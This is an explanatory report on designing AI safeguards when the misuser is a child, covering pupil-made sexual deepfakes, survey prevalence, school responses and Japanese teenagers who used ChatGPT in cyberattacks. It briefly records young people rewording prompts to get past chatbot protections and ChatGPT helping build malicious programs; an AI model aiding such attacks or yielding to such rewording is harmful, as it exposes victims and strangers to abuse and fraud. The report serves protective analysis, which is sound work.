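# Designing AI safeguards when the likely misuser is a child

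## Why most AI safeguards picture an adult misuser

AI safeguards are the rules, filters and penalties that companies and governments use to try to keep people from doing harm with AI. Most of their designers had adults in mind, but some people who misuse AI are children. In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at a private school in Pennsylvania used AI to turn pictures of girls from yearbooks, Instagram and video calls into about 350 fake nudes, which showed at least 59 girls under 18. In March 2026, a judge gave them probation and said that adults would probably be headed for state prison (Scolforo, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, 2026).

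Two teenage boys admitted 59 felony counts, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's announcement, *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The office's Child Predator Section prosecuted them, and although that name fits the offence, it is an odd one for offenders who were minors themselves. AI safeguards have a similar problem. The same rules and filters apply to adult abusers, professional fraudsters and ninth-graders, but many rely on assumptions that are true only of adults.

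A child misuser is a person under 18 who uses an AI system to harm, or try to harm, someone else. The Pennsylvania boys made sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. A nudify app is an app, bot or website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. In many legal systems, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-made sexual images of a real child, whoever made them, so a 14-year-old boy can be guilty of producing it.

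Which tool the boys used is less clear. In March, a lawyer for at least ten of the victims was still hoping to learn the platforms' names through the courts. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that when parents and daughters later sued the school and several AI companies, the complaint did not name the companies. So nobody outside the case can say which safeguards, if any, the boys encountered.

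### The layers of a safeguard

The first safeguard is a company's terms of use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users of its consumer service to be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher age. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid business customers from letting minors use the services without a parent's consent. These terms are contracts, but in most legal systems a 13-year-old can back out of nearly any contract, and few 13-year-olds will have read the terms.

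Under the age rule, a child who ticks a box claiming to be 18 gets an adult's account, and every later check that relies on the account treats the child as an adult. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, calls self-declared ages "trivially bypassed". Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from self-declaration, the weakest, up to identity checks. A newer method is age prediction, in which a model infers from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. A company that knows or guesses that a user is under 18 can apply U18 rules, its own rules for how its AI should treat such users. OpenAI publishes its U18 rules.

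Developers also use examples and feedback to train the model itself to refuse certain requests, including those for sexual images of real people. This layer depends least on who is asking, since a refusal stops a child as well as an adult. But it only works if the misuser goes to a model whose developer trained it to refuse. Nudify apps are built to make these images, so a chatbot's refusals don't protect a girl whose classmate has installed such an app.

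Companies back up the training with misuse classifiers, models that read prompts, outputs or uploads and label those that break a safety policy. Typically a classifier gives each item a score, and the company chooses the score above which it blocks the item or sends it to a human reviewer. Setting this threshold too low causes over-refusal, in which the system turns down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, while setting it too high lets more harm through. The right threshold depends on how users talk, which differs between teenagers and adults.

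*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 empirical studies of children and AI, some of which show how safeguards fail with young users. In one study, classifiers for sexual risk that had been trained on adults posing as minors did poorly on young people's real private conversations on Instagram. Other systems, meant to detect users in crisis, had trouble with teenage exaggeration. A 2025 test found that even the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges between young people and generative AI. All of these tools look for danger to young users, so they offer only indirect evidence about tools meant to detect young users who may endanger others. Still, a classifier that can't tell exaggeration from despair will probably also struggle to tell a bad joke about killing a teacher from a plan to do it.

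After repeated or serious violations, the company warns, suspends or bans the account. A ban hurts someone who values the account, such as a paying subscriber with years of work stored in it. A 13-year-old may be using a free app that needs no account, or a parent's tablet, where a ban would affect the parent. Children also often do this together, and the Pennsylvania charges included conspiracy. If one pupil supplies the photograph and another runs the app, the company can close at most one of their accounts, and the pictures are already on other people's phones.

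US federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports on to police. This is the right process for an adult who trades such images. When the misuser is a child, the same report may lead to a police investigation of something a school could have dealt with. It may also lead to no action, because the child is below the age of criminal responsibility (10 in England and Wales, 14 in Germany) and cannot be prosecuted.

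The criminal law backs all of this up, but it deters people only if they know that an act is a crime and care about the penalty. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other, and laws aren’t keeping up* cites a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that combats online abuse, in which people who had committed image-based sexual abuse said the threat of jail was among the strongest deterrents. But those answers were self-reports from before nudify apps reached schools, and most teenagers don't follow changes in the criminal code.

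Heavy penalties can also discourage prosecution. Louisiana sets a five-year minimum jail sentence for AI-made CSAM, whatever the offender's age. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, told The Markup that prosecutors who must choose between adult penalties and no charge will mostly choose no charge.

Juvenile justice also uses diversion, which means dealing with a young offender outside formal prosecution, for example through education or counselling. Another approach is restorative justice, in which the offender acknowledges the harm and makes amends, and the victim takes part only by choice. An AI company can't do either by closing an account. Both require someone who knows the children, and the usual process of flagging misuse with a classifier, banning the user and reporting them to the police has no obvious place for that person.

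### A different threat model

In security engineering, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and how long they will keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses the usual threat model for AI misuse. It describes "malicious actors" and criminals. In its examples, scammers clone a voice and get an executive to transfer millions, and skilled people strip the watermarks from AI-made images.

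The defences the report lists are suited to stopping these people. Developers can restrict a model to vetted users or add classifiers and filters. Warning labels and watermarks help the public recognise a fake. An engineer who expects a skilled and persistent adult will also want to know whether a refusal holds up against a week of attacks.

By comparison, the 13-year-old boy in Wisconsin whom The Markup describes used a photo of a classmate to make a deepfake nude and shared it on Snapchat. He needed very little skill because somebody else had already built the tool. Adolescents find such tools through app stores, social media and ordinary web searches, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a paper on the harms of such images. He knew the girl, and he had a ready audience of people who knew them both.

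Different defences matter when the likely misuser is a child. Labels and watermarks guard against deception, which is hardly the main problem in a school. A fake picture humiliates a girl even if everyone in her class knows it is fake. Bengio and colleagues note that some content, such as CSAM, does harm even when people correctly identify it as AI-generated. Speed also matters more. A two-day account review may be quick enough to interrupt a long-running fraud, but by then a picture has gone round the whole year group.

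Some safeguards should work better against children because children have less skill. A child who acts on impulse with a ready-made app may give up at an obstacle that a determined adult would easily get around, such as the app's absence from the store. If so, a safeguard that fails against experts could still prevent a good deal of harm in schools, and tests that use only expert attackers would miss this benefit.

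Some teenagers resemble the adult misuser that most safeguards assume. Police have arrested minors over hacking with a chatbot's help, and Saha and colleagues mention a 17-year-old in Spain whom police investigated on suspicion of making fake nudes of 16 classmates and selling them. A technically gifted 16-year-old can have an adult's skill and persistence but still legally be a child. Such a teenager can also pass a method on to classmates who would never have found it, so the two threat models are harder to separate than they seem.

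In Saha and colleagues' words, the general problem is that "the protected population is also an adversary." Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, since guardians in the study they cite on moderation in social virtual reality only warned that children *could* find workarounds. But other studies in the review record young people rewording prompts to get past a chatbot's protections. None of the 100 papers tested a safeguard after its users had had time to adapt to it.

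### Children in the research: mostly victims

Research on AI and children has grown quickly, and nearly all of it is about what AI does to them. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents that affected at least one minor. They coded the harm in each incident and the main failure behind it, but not who caused it.

The gap is largest for sexualization and sexual exploitation, where child misusers would be expected to appear. This harm accounts for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and the coders gave "malicious use" as the main failure in 100 of them. The dataset doesn't show how many of those 100 were committed by classmates. Its codebook illustrates the category with both a high-school student who makes fake nudes of classmates and an adult who generates thousands of abuse images of young children. The failure codes are also not very reliable, since agreement between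 coders reached only 0.67 on a scale where researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions. The team wants later versions to record the harmed party's role. Their proposed fields for official incident reports include an age band, but not whether a child caused the harm.

A worked example from Jiao and colleagues shows how this framing steers the analysis. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, ran photos of female classmates through a commercial nudify app. Jiao and colleagues point out that the depicted girls never used the app, so controls on the user "cannot reach this case", and they recommend that image tools verify the consent of the person shown. They are right that no setting on a girl's own account could have protected her. But the app's users were also pupils, and a working age check would have applied to them if the app's maker had been willing to install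 one.

Saha and colleagues, whose review gives the broadest picture of the field, define youth AI safety as the protection of young people from harm through AI. Sexual deepfakes made by pupils fall under "Misuse and Exploitation", one of the review's nine risk categories, along with misinformation and manipulative commercial design. Much of what the review reports about these deepfakes comes from teachers. The review found 52 protective measures of all kinds, of which researchers had evaluated only 13 and 24 were still proposals.

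The review attributes this to a division of labour in which "the community that studies children does not touch the model" and the people who shape the models do not study children. The search results partly support this explanation. Of 379 records screened from IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, one qualified. But the search covered only computing venues, so it would have missed work by criminologists who study young offenders. The review therefore shows that the people who design safeguards seldom study children as misusers, but it does not show that nobody does.

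The literature on AI misuse has the opposite gap. The *International AI Safety Report* gives child perpetrators a few sentences in its section on criminal uses of AI content. Bengio and colleagues say that the overall prevalence is unclear and that reported incidents are rising. Part of their evidence is a study of 17 American educators, although larger surveys of pupils exist. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-made CSAM, argues that most AI safety frameworks deal with such material inadequately, whoever makes it. It adds that strict limits on access to CSAM, which it considers necessary, keep researchers from using many of their ordinary methods to build and test defences.

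### Offender and victim at once

Sorting children into victims and perpetrators can also fail in individual cases, as when a school punishes a child before anyone recognises her as a victim. In the autumn of 2025, AI-made nudes of a 13-year-old girl and her friends circulated at a Louisiana middle school. The girls asked a guidance counsellor and then a sheriff's deputy for help. The adults couldn't find the images, since Snapchat deletes messages seconds after someone views them, and the principal doubted that the images existed, according to Fortune (2025). The girl started a fight with a boy she accused of making them, and the school expelled her. The authorities later charged two boys, as the Associated Press reported in *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025).

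She had not misused AI herself, but a child in a case like hers can also be both a misuser and a victim. Teachers in one study that Saha and colleagues reviewed described pupils who used fake explicit images to pressure others into meeting their demands. If the demand is for a picture of somebody else, the pupil who gives in becomes a misuser while still being a victim of blackmail. The same body of work mentions false accusations about who made an image. A company that sees only one upload from one account will not know about the blackmail or the false accusations.

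In a differentiated response, the system refuses a harmful request from anyone, so the girl in the uploaded photograph gets the same protection whoever is asking. What happens next depends on the user's likely age, the severity of the act and whether the user has attempted it before. The company's estimate of the user's age, which may be wrong, therefore helps to decide whether a 13-year-old's first attempt ends in a warning or a police file.

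## Sexual deepfakes made by pupils and how schools respond

A school usually has to choose between a warning and a police report before any company does, because the pictures are circulating among its pupils. It also doesn't know how unusual its case is, because surveys differ widely. Depending on the survey, 4%, 6%, 7% or 36% of young respondents said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them.

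### What the surveys asked

Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about "deepfake nudes" in autumn 2024 and published the results in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) covers a newer survey wave from November and December 2025.

Researchers at Palacký University in the Czech Republic have surveyed far more pupils. *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* (2025), a preprint, is based on their 2024 survey. Over 42,000 pupils took part in the 2025 wave, according to BB.LV's *Online Traps* (2026), and some of the findings are on bezpecnyinternet.cz, a Czech online-safety site.

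UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) reports household surveys from 11 countries, part of a joint project with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 557 American teenagers, and its results differ from those of every other study.

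| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Someone made a deepfake nude of me | 6% |
| | | I know someone who, as a minor, had one made or shared of them | 13% |
| | | I know someone who, as a minor, made one of another minor | 7% |
| | | I have made one of someone else | 2% |
| Thorn, 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17 | I have seen one of another child | 7% |
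| | | Someone made one of me | 4% |
| | | I have made one of someone else | 2% |
| *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes*, 2024 | 27,336 Czech pupils | I have made a nude with AI | 2.77% |
| bezpecnyinternet.cz, 2025 | Over 42,000 Czech pupils | Someone used AI to make an undressed photo of me | Over 7% |
| UNICEF | Children aged 12–17 in 11 countries | Someone turned my picture into a sexual deepfake in the past year | Up to 1 in 25 |
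| Steel, 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone made an AI nude of me without my consent | 36.3% |
| | | I have used a nudify tool on a picture of myself | 55.3% |

In Thorn's first sample of 1,200 people, 24 (2%) admitted making a deepfake nude. Of these, 62% had depicted an adult and 36% a minor, and some of the 24 were over 18 themselves. So at most about nine people admitted that, like the two boys in Pennsylvania, they had made a fake nude of another child while still children themselves.

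Very small percentages are also easy to distort. If one respondent in a hundred ticks "yes" as a joke, a true rate of 1% becomes 2%. But Thorn expects shame to cause undercounting, particularly because parents had to agree before anyone under 18 could take part. The Czech survey has the same weaknesses, but its 2.77% represents about 757 pupils, enough to compare groups. Boys were 3.56 times as likely as girls to have made such a picture, while differences by age and type of school were negligible. In Thorn's newer wave, girls admitted it more often than boys (3% against 1%). The Czech result is the better guide, because only about 13 teenagers in Thorn's wave admitted making one.

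Another Czech survey helps to put an upper limit on how many children make sexual deepfakes. In Masaryk University's *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (2026), 4.2% of respondents aged 9 to 17 said they made deepfake photos or videos of any kind, including harmless ones. The survey had over 2,600 responses, so it is hard to believe that 10% or 20% of children that age make sexual ones.

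This makes Steel's result, that over half of American teenagers have nudified a picture of themselves, look very doubtful. Three months earlier, only 31% of the teenagers in Thorn's sample had heard the term "deepfake nudes". Steel defined nudification tools as software "that shows what individuals might look like without clothing", and some respondents may have taken this to include apps for trying on clothes. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which included the questions, 967 agreed, and Steel warns that these families may differ from those that refused. Of the 936 respondents who went on to the survey, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, for which the panel company had supposedly selected them. Steel discarded their answers, but a panel with so many wrong ages probably has other errors too. The remaining answers hardly varied with age or race, which could also be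 a result of many people clicking at random.

### Why knowing of a case is not a rate of offending

The larger percentages in news stories often come from questions about other people. In polling by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, 15% of high-school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. If everyone at a school of 2,000 pupils hears about the same picture, all 2,000 can truthfully answer yes.

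The share of teenagers who know someone who has made a sexual deepfake can be very different from the share who have made one. Suppose every teenager knows 50 others well enough to hear about something like this, and makers are spread evenly among them. If no maker kept it secret, 7% of teenagers would know one when only about one teenager in 700 was a maker, and nearly two-thirds would know one if 2% were makers. But some makers may tell no one, and a survey like this misses them, so the true share of makers could also be higher than 7%. The 7% in Thorn's survey is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of teenagers who are makers.

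In 2023, 11% of 1,040 minors told Thorn they believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, which is weaker evidence than knowing that they had. People can easily change the meaning of such figures when they repeat them. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, a 2026 paper, cites the later survey of 1,200 people for the claim that one in ten minors *know* of such cases, although only 7% of that sample knew a maker. It also cites an English survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could mean appearing in one, receiving one or just coming across one.

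The number of children depicted doesn't show how many pupils make the pictures, because the maker may be an adult. In the Czech survey of 2025, over 68% of the pupils depicted, and almost 74% of the boys depicted, said that someone had also blackmailed them. BB.LV describes blackmailers who pose as a girl, exchange intimate photos with a boy and then threaten to send his to his family. They may have made some of the fakes that pupils reported. In the same survey, boys appeared in fakes more often than girls. Dominik Voraček, a researcher on the study, had not expected this, and thinks that boys are responsible for the fakes of both sexes. Thorn also found a higher rate among boys aged 13 and 14 than among girls of that age, 10% against 4%, though from fewer than 150 respondents of each sex. In nearly all the school cases in the news, the victims are girls. The boys in the surveys may be targets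 of blackmail or of jokes by their friends, or they may have answered less carefully, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The two Thorn surveys also don't show that the problem is shrinking. The share of teenagers depicted in sexual deepfakes was 6% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, but with about 700 teenagers in each sample, the difference can easily be chance.

### What the press and the police count

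In April 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the magazine WIRED released a map of school cases worldwide. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* counts 88 incidents in 28 countries. Indicator notes that the total of 640 is too low because many of the news articles behind the map don't say how many pupils were affected. The Pennsylvania case, with at least 59 girls, would alone make up about a tenth of the total.

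There are roughly 20 million Americans aged 13 to 17, and if 4% of them have been the subject of a sexual deepfake, that is about 800,000 people in one country. A case reaches the map only if someone discovers the picture and tells an adult, the adult acts on it, and a journalist hears of it and publishes a story, which helps explain the gap between 640 and 800,000. Cases with many victims, angry parents or a police investigation are the most likely to be included. The map is therefore useful for studying how incidents go wrong, but not for estimating how many there are.

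Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) mentions a rise in AI-related child abuse cases in the United States from 4,700 in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024, but these figures match the number of reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received, which is different from the number of cases. Several companies may report the same picture, most reports don't identify an offender's age, and the total jumps when one large company starts to scan its data more thoroughly. If a school suspends a boy without reporting the incident to anyone, it isn't counted. The article also says that UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children "means roughly one in every 25", but UNICEF gives that rate only for some of the 11 countries.

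People who work on the problem also disagree about how common it is. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu of Stanford University interviewed 52 of them, and some thought fake nudes were common in schools while others hadn't heard of the problem. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a summary for policymakers, concludes that the frequency is unclear but probably "not overwhelmingly high". If 2% of pupils have ever made such a picture, that is about 20 pupils in a secondary school of 1,000, and the head may never hear of any of them.

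### How an incident unfolds

A pupil making a sexual deepfake starts with an ordinary photograph, which may come from social media or, as Pfefferkorn notes, from the school's own website. A girl who keeps her social media accounts private is still at risk, because her school may have published her picture. 404 Media's *No One Knows How to Deal With 'Student-on-Student' AI CSAM* reports that a police officer told the Stanford researchers a child could download an app in a minute and take the photograph in another half a minute.

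More pupils become involved once the picture spreads. A boy in Hingham, Massachusetts, made a deepfake of a girl at his middle school and sent it to other children on Snapchat, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. In Thorn's survey, 10% knew someone who had passed on a deepfake nude of a minor, while 7% knew someone who had made one. A school that looks only for the pupil who made the picture will miss those who did much of the damage by spreading it.

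Pupils almost always find out before adults do. Singer (2024) reported in the New York Times that tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey went to administrators in October 2023 about pictures that boys in their class had made. Many victims don't go to anyone at school. In a Thorn survey, 42% of people who had never been depicted said they would tell the school, but only 23% of the 82 who had been depicted had done so. The gap was wider for parents (62% against 34%) and the police (53% against 21%). Eighty-two people is a small sample, but in a Czech study, 58% of children who had experienced online aggression also told nobody.

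Pupils seem even less likely to speak up when they are close to the case. The Decoder's *Deepfake nudes* describes a study with 30 respondents in which the more involved pupils were, the less willing they were to bring in a teacher and the more they wanted to cover the matter up. Only seven of the 30 would confront the person who had made the picture. An anonymous tip line avoids some of this reluctance, since a pupil who has seen the picture can report it without classmates knowing who did.

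In the two American cases that drew the most criticism, though, the adults knew early and still responded badly. The girls at the Louisiana middle school told a counsellor on the day they heard about the pictures. At Lancaster Country Day School, the private school in Pennsylvania, a tip reached the administration in November 2023 through Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous line.

In Louisiana, the staff wanted to see the pictures before they acted, although schools have good reason not to collect copies of what may legally be CSAM. A school that insists on seeing the pictures will often end up doing nothing. On the bus home that afternoon, a boy was showing one of them to a friend when a fight broke out, the Associated Press reported. Schools know how to punish fights, and the girl was expelled and spent more than ten weeks at an alternative school. The sheriff's office took several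 weeks to charge the two boys and did not charge her.

The school punished the behaviour it could see without recognising its cause. Staff could have acted on what the girls told them without finding a picture or deciding who was guilty. They could have kept the boy and the girls on different buses that day, called the parents and left the phones for the police to examine.

The administrators in Lancaster had better information but did not share it. The police learned of the pictures around the middle of 2024, and prosecutors charged the two boys that December, 13 months after the tip. The boys made the pictures in 2023 and 2024, so they may have made some of them after the school already knew. During that time, most of the girls' parents could not look after their daughters because nobody had told them anything was wrong.

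A school's response can add to the harm victims suffer. 404 Media reports that one girl wrote to her school that she could no longer concentrate or feel safe there, and she listed the investigation, the press coverage and the meetings with administrators among the causes. A mother worried that teachers would hesitate to write her daughter a good college recommendation. In a case that Indicator quotes from USA Today, a girl became afraid to go to the pharmacy in case other customers had seen the deepfake.

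### Why schools get it wrong

The Stanford study is the fullest account of how schools handle these cases. The researchers interviewed people between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly in the United States. Through public records requests, they also got documents about five schools in four districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington. Pfefferkorn reports that schools often act slowly on a tip, focus more on discipline than on the victim, and tell the authorities late.

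Part of the reason is that many school staff have had no guidance or training. A company that trains schools told the researchers that many schools have a plan for an active shooter, but that it had never heard of a school with a plan for fake nudes, or even real ones. In a Center for Democracy and Technology poll cited by 404 Media, 62% of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling intimate images shared without consent, real or fake. In another survey, from 2024, 56% of teachers and principals said they had received no training on AI deepfakes.

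The law on reporting is also unclear. In most American states, school staff must report suspected child sexual abuse to the police or to child welfare services. The definition of abuse includes using a child to produce CSAM, but a girl whose classmate uses an app to make a sexual deepfake from her yearbook photo took no part in making it. Pfefferkorn says this leaves teachers unsure whether the duty applies. An earlier 404 Media investigation found that administrators at a Washington State school, who were unfamiliar with the technology, at first failed to report a case where the duty did apply.

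Some interviewees gave a less charitable explanation, that schools want to hide the matter. A private school that depends on fees has an obvious motive. But from outside, a head who is hiding a scandal looks much like one waiting for legal advice, and the study can't show how often each occurs.

The sample also limits what the study can show. The 52 people interviewed included nine employees of nonprofits, eight from online platforms, eight from organisations that train schools, six current or former police officers and two victims, but only one teacher. The researchers could not get an interview with any school leaders. They also chose the five schools from news reports, so they would have missed a school that dealt with an incident quickly and kept it out of the papers. The study therefore can't estimate how often schools fail, though it explains well why they do.

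Better data would have to come from schools, but American privacy law makes them cautious about releasing any. Pfefferkorn suggests that they share totals or anonymised records with researchers, who could check, for example, whether schools punish some groups of pupils more harshly than others for the same act. In a small school, even an anonymised record may be enough to identify the girl depicted.

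### Plans and punishments

Most of the study's advice to schools is about preparing for an incident. According to 404 Media's summary, a school should set up an anonymous way to report and make sure that no pupil gets into trouble for using it. It should also ask its lawyers in which cases it has a duty to call the authorities, and draft a message to families in advance. A victim should get counselling from someone outside the school and some allowance in her schoolwork.

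The offer of outside counselling matters because a girl may no longer trust the staff who doubted her. The rule against punishing those who report is hard to apply because a pupil who reports a picture has usually seen it, may have it on a phone and may have forwarded it before having second thoughts. If the school treats that pupil like the boy who made the picture, the next pupil who sees one won't report it.

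None of this would have helped much in Lancaster unless the plan had also said who must call the police and by when. The anonymous line there worked, but the case stalled with the people who received the tip. The simplest remedy is to send each tip to more than one person, including at least one outside the school.

Pfefferkorn recommends that states rewrite their reporting laws to cover fake nudes explicitly and consider defining them as a form of cyberbullying. The second idea has practical appeal because almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy. A Texas bill would have required districts to address making and sharing fake nudes in their bullying policies, and would have let schools discipline pupils who released or threatened to release such images. Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, likewise argues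 that schools need to amend their cyberbullying policies.

Bullying policies can fit sexual deepfakes poorly because they often assume repeated behaviour between pupils whom a teacher can bring together to talk it over. A single fake nude can do serious harm, and the girl may be very unwilling to meet the boy who made it. If schools classify these cases as bullying, they will need separate rules for them, or staff will default to mediation out of habit.

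People disagree about how to punish pupils who make sexual deepfakes. The Stanford team's interviewees suggested counselling, education or a transfer to another school, and several doubted that criminal charges were right for children. Others rejected the idea that these were just "kids making bad decisions" and wanted prosecution. Pfefferkorn shares the doubts about criminal charges and argues that children should not face the same consequences as adults.

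Whether or not a school punishes anyone, it has to keep the pupils apart, which means moving one of them. In the Louisiana case, the victim had to move. Moving the accused boy before the facts are established can also be unjust, especially where pupils make false accusations about who produced an image. Changing his class or bus for a few days is easier to reverse than an expulsion, and it protects the girl just as well during the first week, when the pictures are spreading fastest.

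### Lessons, and the risk of advertising the apps

Most schools don't talk to pupils about nudify apps, judging by the Stanford interviews, and those that teach about online exploitation often start only after an incident. A reasonable argument for saying nothing is that a teacher who tells 200 thirteen-year-olds that a free app can make fake nudes of their classmates may give some of them the idea. Because of this risk, the Stanford researchers made no recommendation on whether schools should discuss the apps with pupils.

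The worry that lessons will introduce pupils to deepfake apps matters less if most pupils already know about them. In a 2024 Thorn survey, about three in five teenagers had never heard the term "deepfake nudes", though some of them may have known the apps under another name. A lesson would introduce the idea to those who knew neither. But pupils also come across the apps through advertisements and friends, so a school's decision to teach about them mostly affects whether pupils get a warning when they first hear of them. The case for silence was stronger in 2023, when few teenagers had come across the apps, and it weakens every year.

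Lessons are more useful when they cover what to do if a friend shows you a fake nude. Telling pupils that these pictures are harmful and illegal mostly repeats what they know, since 84% of Thorn's respondents thought the pictures harmed the person shown and 80% thought it was illegal for a minor to make one of another minor. Far more pupils will be shown one than will ever think of making one, and a teacher can discuss that situation without naming an app or explaining how one works.

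A Czech lesson plan in Nečasová's *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Primary and Secondary Schools* takes this approach. Pupils read an invented WhatsApp conversation about a fake nude, work out what happened and what part each person played, and suggest how a witness could respond safely. This leads them to consider the child who forwards the picture as much as the one who made it.

Steel wants such teaching to start before age 13, because the teenagers in his survey reported similar behaviour at every age. His numbers are weak evidence for this, but the Czech survey of 27,336 pupils also found little difference by age. However, younger children are the least likely to have heard of the apps, so a lesson early enough to prevent misuse is also the most likely to give them the idea. For ten-year-olds, a lesson about consent and forwarding pictures that doesn't mention AI may be better.

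No one knows whether any of these lessons prevents fake nudes, and Pfefferkorn lists the effectiveness of training among the questions for future research. A trial would have to be large. If 2% of pupils make such pictures and a lesson halves that, researchers would need about 2,300 pupils with the lesson and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because pupils at the same school influence each other. A trial of that size could also show whether the lesson advertises the apps and leads more pupils to try them. The template for Nečasová's lesson has a field for the number of pilot tests, which still contained the placeholder "XX" in the November 2025 version.

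## Hacking, fraud and planned violence by teenagers using chatbots

Teenagers have also used ordinary chatbots in crimes that take more work than making a sexual deepfake, which requires a photo and an app and usually targets a classmate. These crimes mostly hurt strangers. The best-documented examples come from Japan, where police arrested boys over three attacks on companies between February 2025 and July 2026. The boys had used ChatGPT, and they admitted the allegations. It is less clear how much ChatGPT added to what they could already do, which AI researchers call "uplift".

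### Three cases in Japan

The boys in the earliest case were 14, 15 and 16. The Japan Times (2025) reports that they logged in to Rakuten Mobile, a large phone company, with other people's passwords and took out phone contracts, which they sold for cryptocurrency. Police arrested them over 105 contracts but believe the boys obtained about 2,500 and made ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). The boys spent the money at online casinos and on game consoles.

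The 16-year-old led the development of a program that logged in and signed up automatically. The Japan Times reports that the program used ChatGPT, while according to The Jordan Times' *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts*, the boys allegedly used ChatGPT to develop it. The three boys could have signed up for the 2,500 contracts by hand, since that is only 14 a day over about six months. The program would have mattered more if most of the stolen passwords didn't work and the boys had to try many of them.

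The boys needed the passwords, which they bought from someone they had met on the messaging app Telegram. One of them told investigators that they had picked Rakuten for its lax identity checks, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025).

In January 2025, a 17-year-old in Osaka allegedly used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. He clearly had considerable skill of his own. According to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. He announced the attack on social media beforehand and reported its success live. Police have not confirmed any misuse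 of the records.

The police believe ChatGPT helped him create and modify the program, so its safeguards failed to stop him. But a prize-winner who enjoys finding weaknesses could probably have written such a program without help, though more slowly.

The suspect in the most recent case was 15 when police arrested him. On 4 November 2025, he allegedly cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in under four hours. The company blocked him, but he got back in about 30 times. Jiji Press's *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that he had started programming around fourth grade and found the weakness in the service himself. He then used ChatGPT to create the malicious program.

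He described a smaller role for ChatGPT. According to Hiru News' *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, a reprint from the Japanese daily Asahi Shimbun, he told police that he had written the code for cancelling accounts himself. It ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT and finished the program in a different programming language. Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* still has "ChatGPT-generated malware" in its headline. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected*, states that the use of AI "directly contributed to the harm". An AI writes these entries from news stories, so this statement is not independent evidence.

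The boy's and the database's descriptions could both be accurate. The program cancelled about 200 accounts a minute while the company was trying to stop it. The reports don't give the speed of his slower first version, but at a tenth of that rate it would have cancelled fewer than 5,000 accounts in the same time. In that case, ChatGPT would have accounted for most of the damage by speeding up the program, even if it added nothing to his ability to break in.

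The chat logs would be better evidence of how much help the 15-year-old got than his own account. He might play down the help if he is proud of his programming, or exaggerate it if he is frightened of the court.

### Experts without AI, beginners with it

Teenagers also carry out attacks of this size with no sign of AI. In April 2026, French police detained a 15-year-old on suspicion of helping to steal data from the state agency for secure identity documents. Someone had offered between 12 and 18 million lines of the data for sale on criminal forums. The announcement by the Parquet de Paris (2026), the Paris prosecutor's office, does not mention AI. The 15-year-old may still have used it, but the case is a reason not to assume the Osaka boy needed it.

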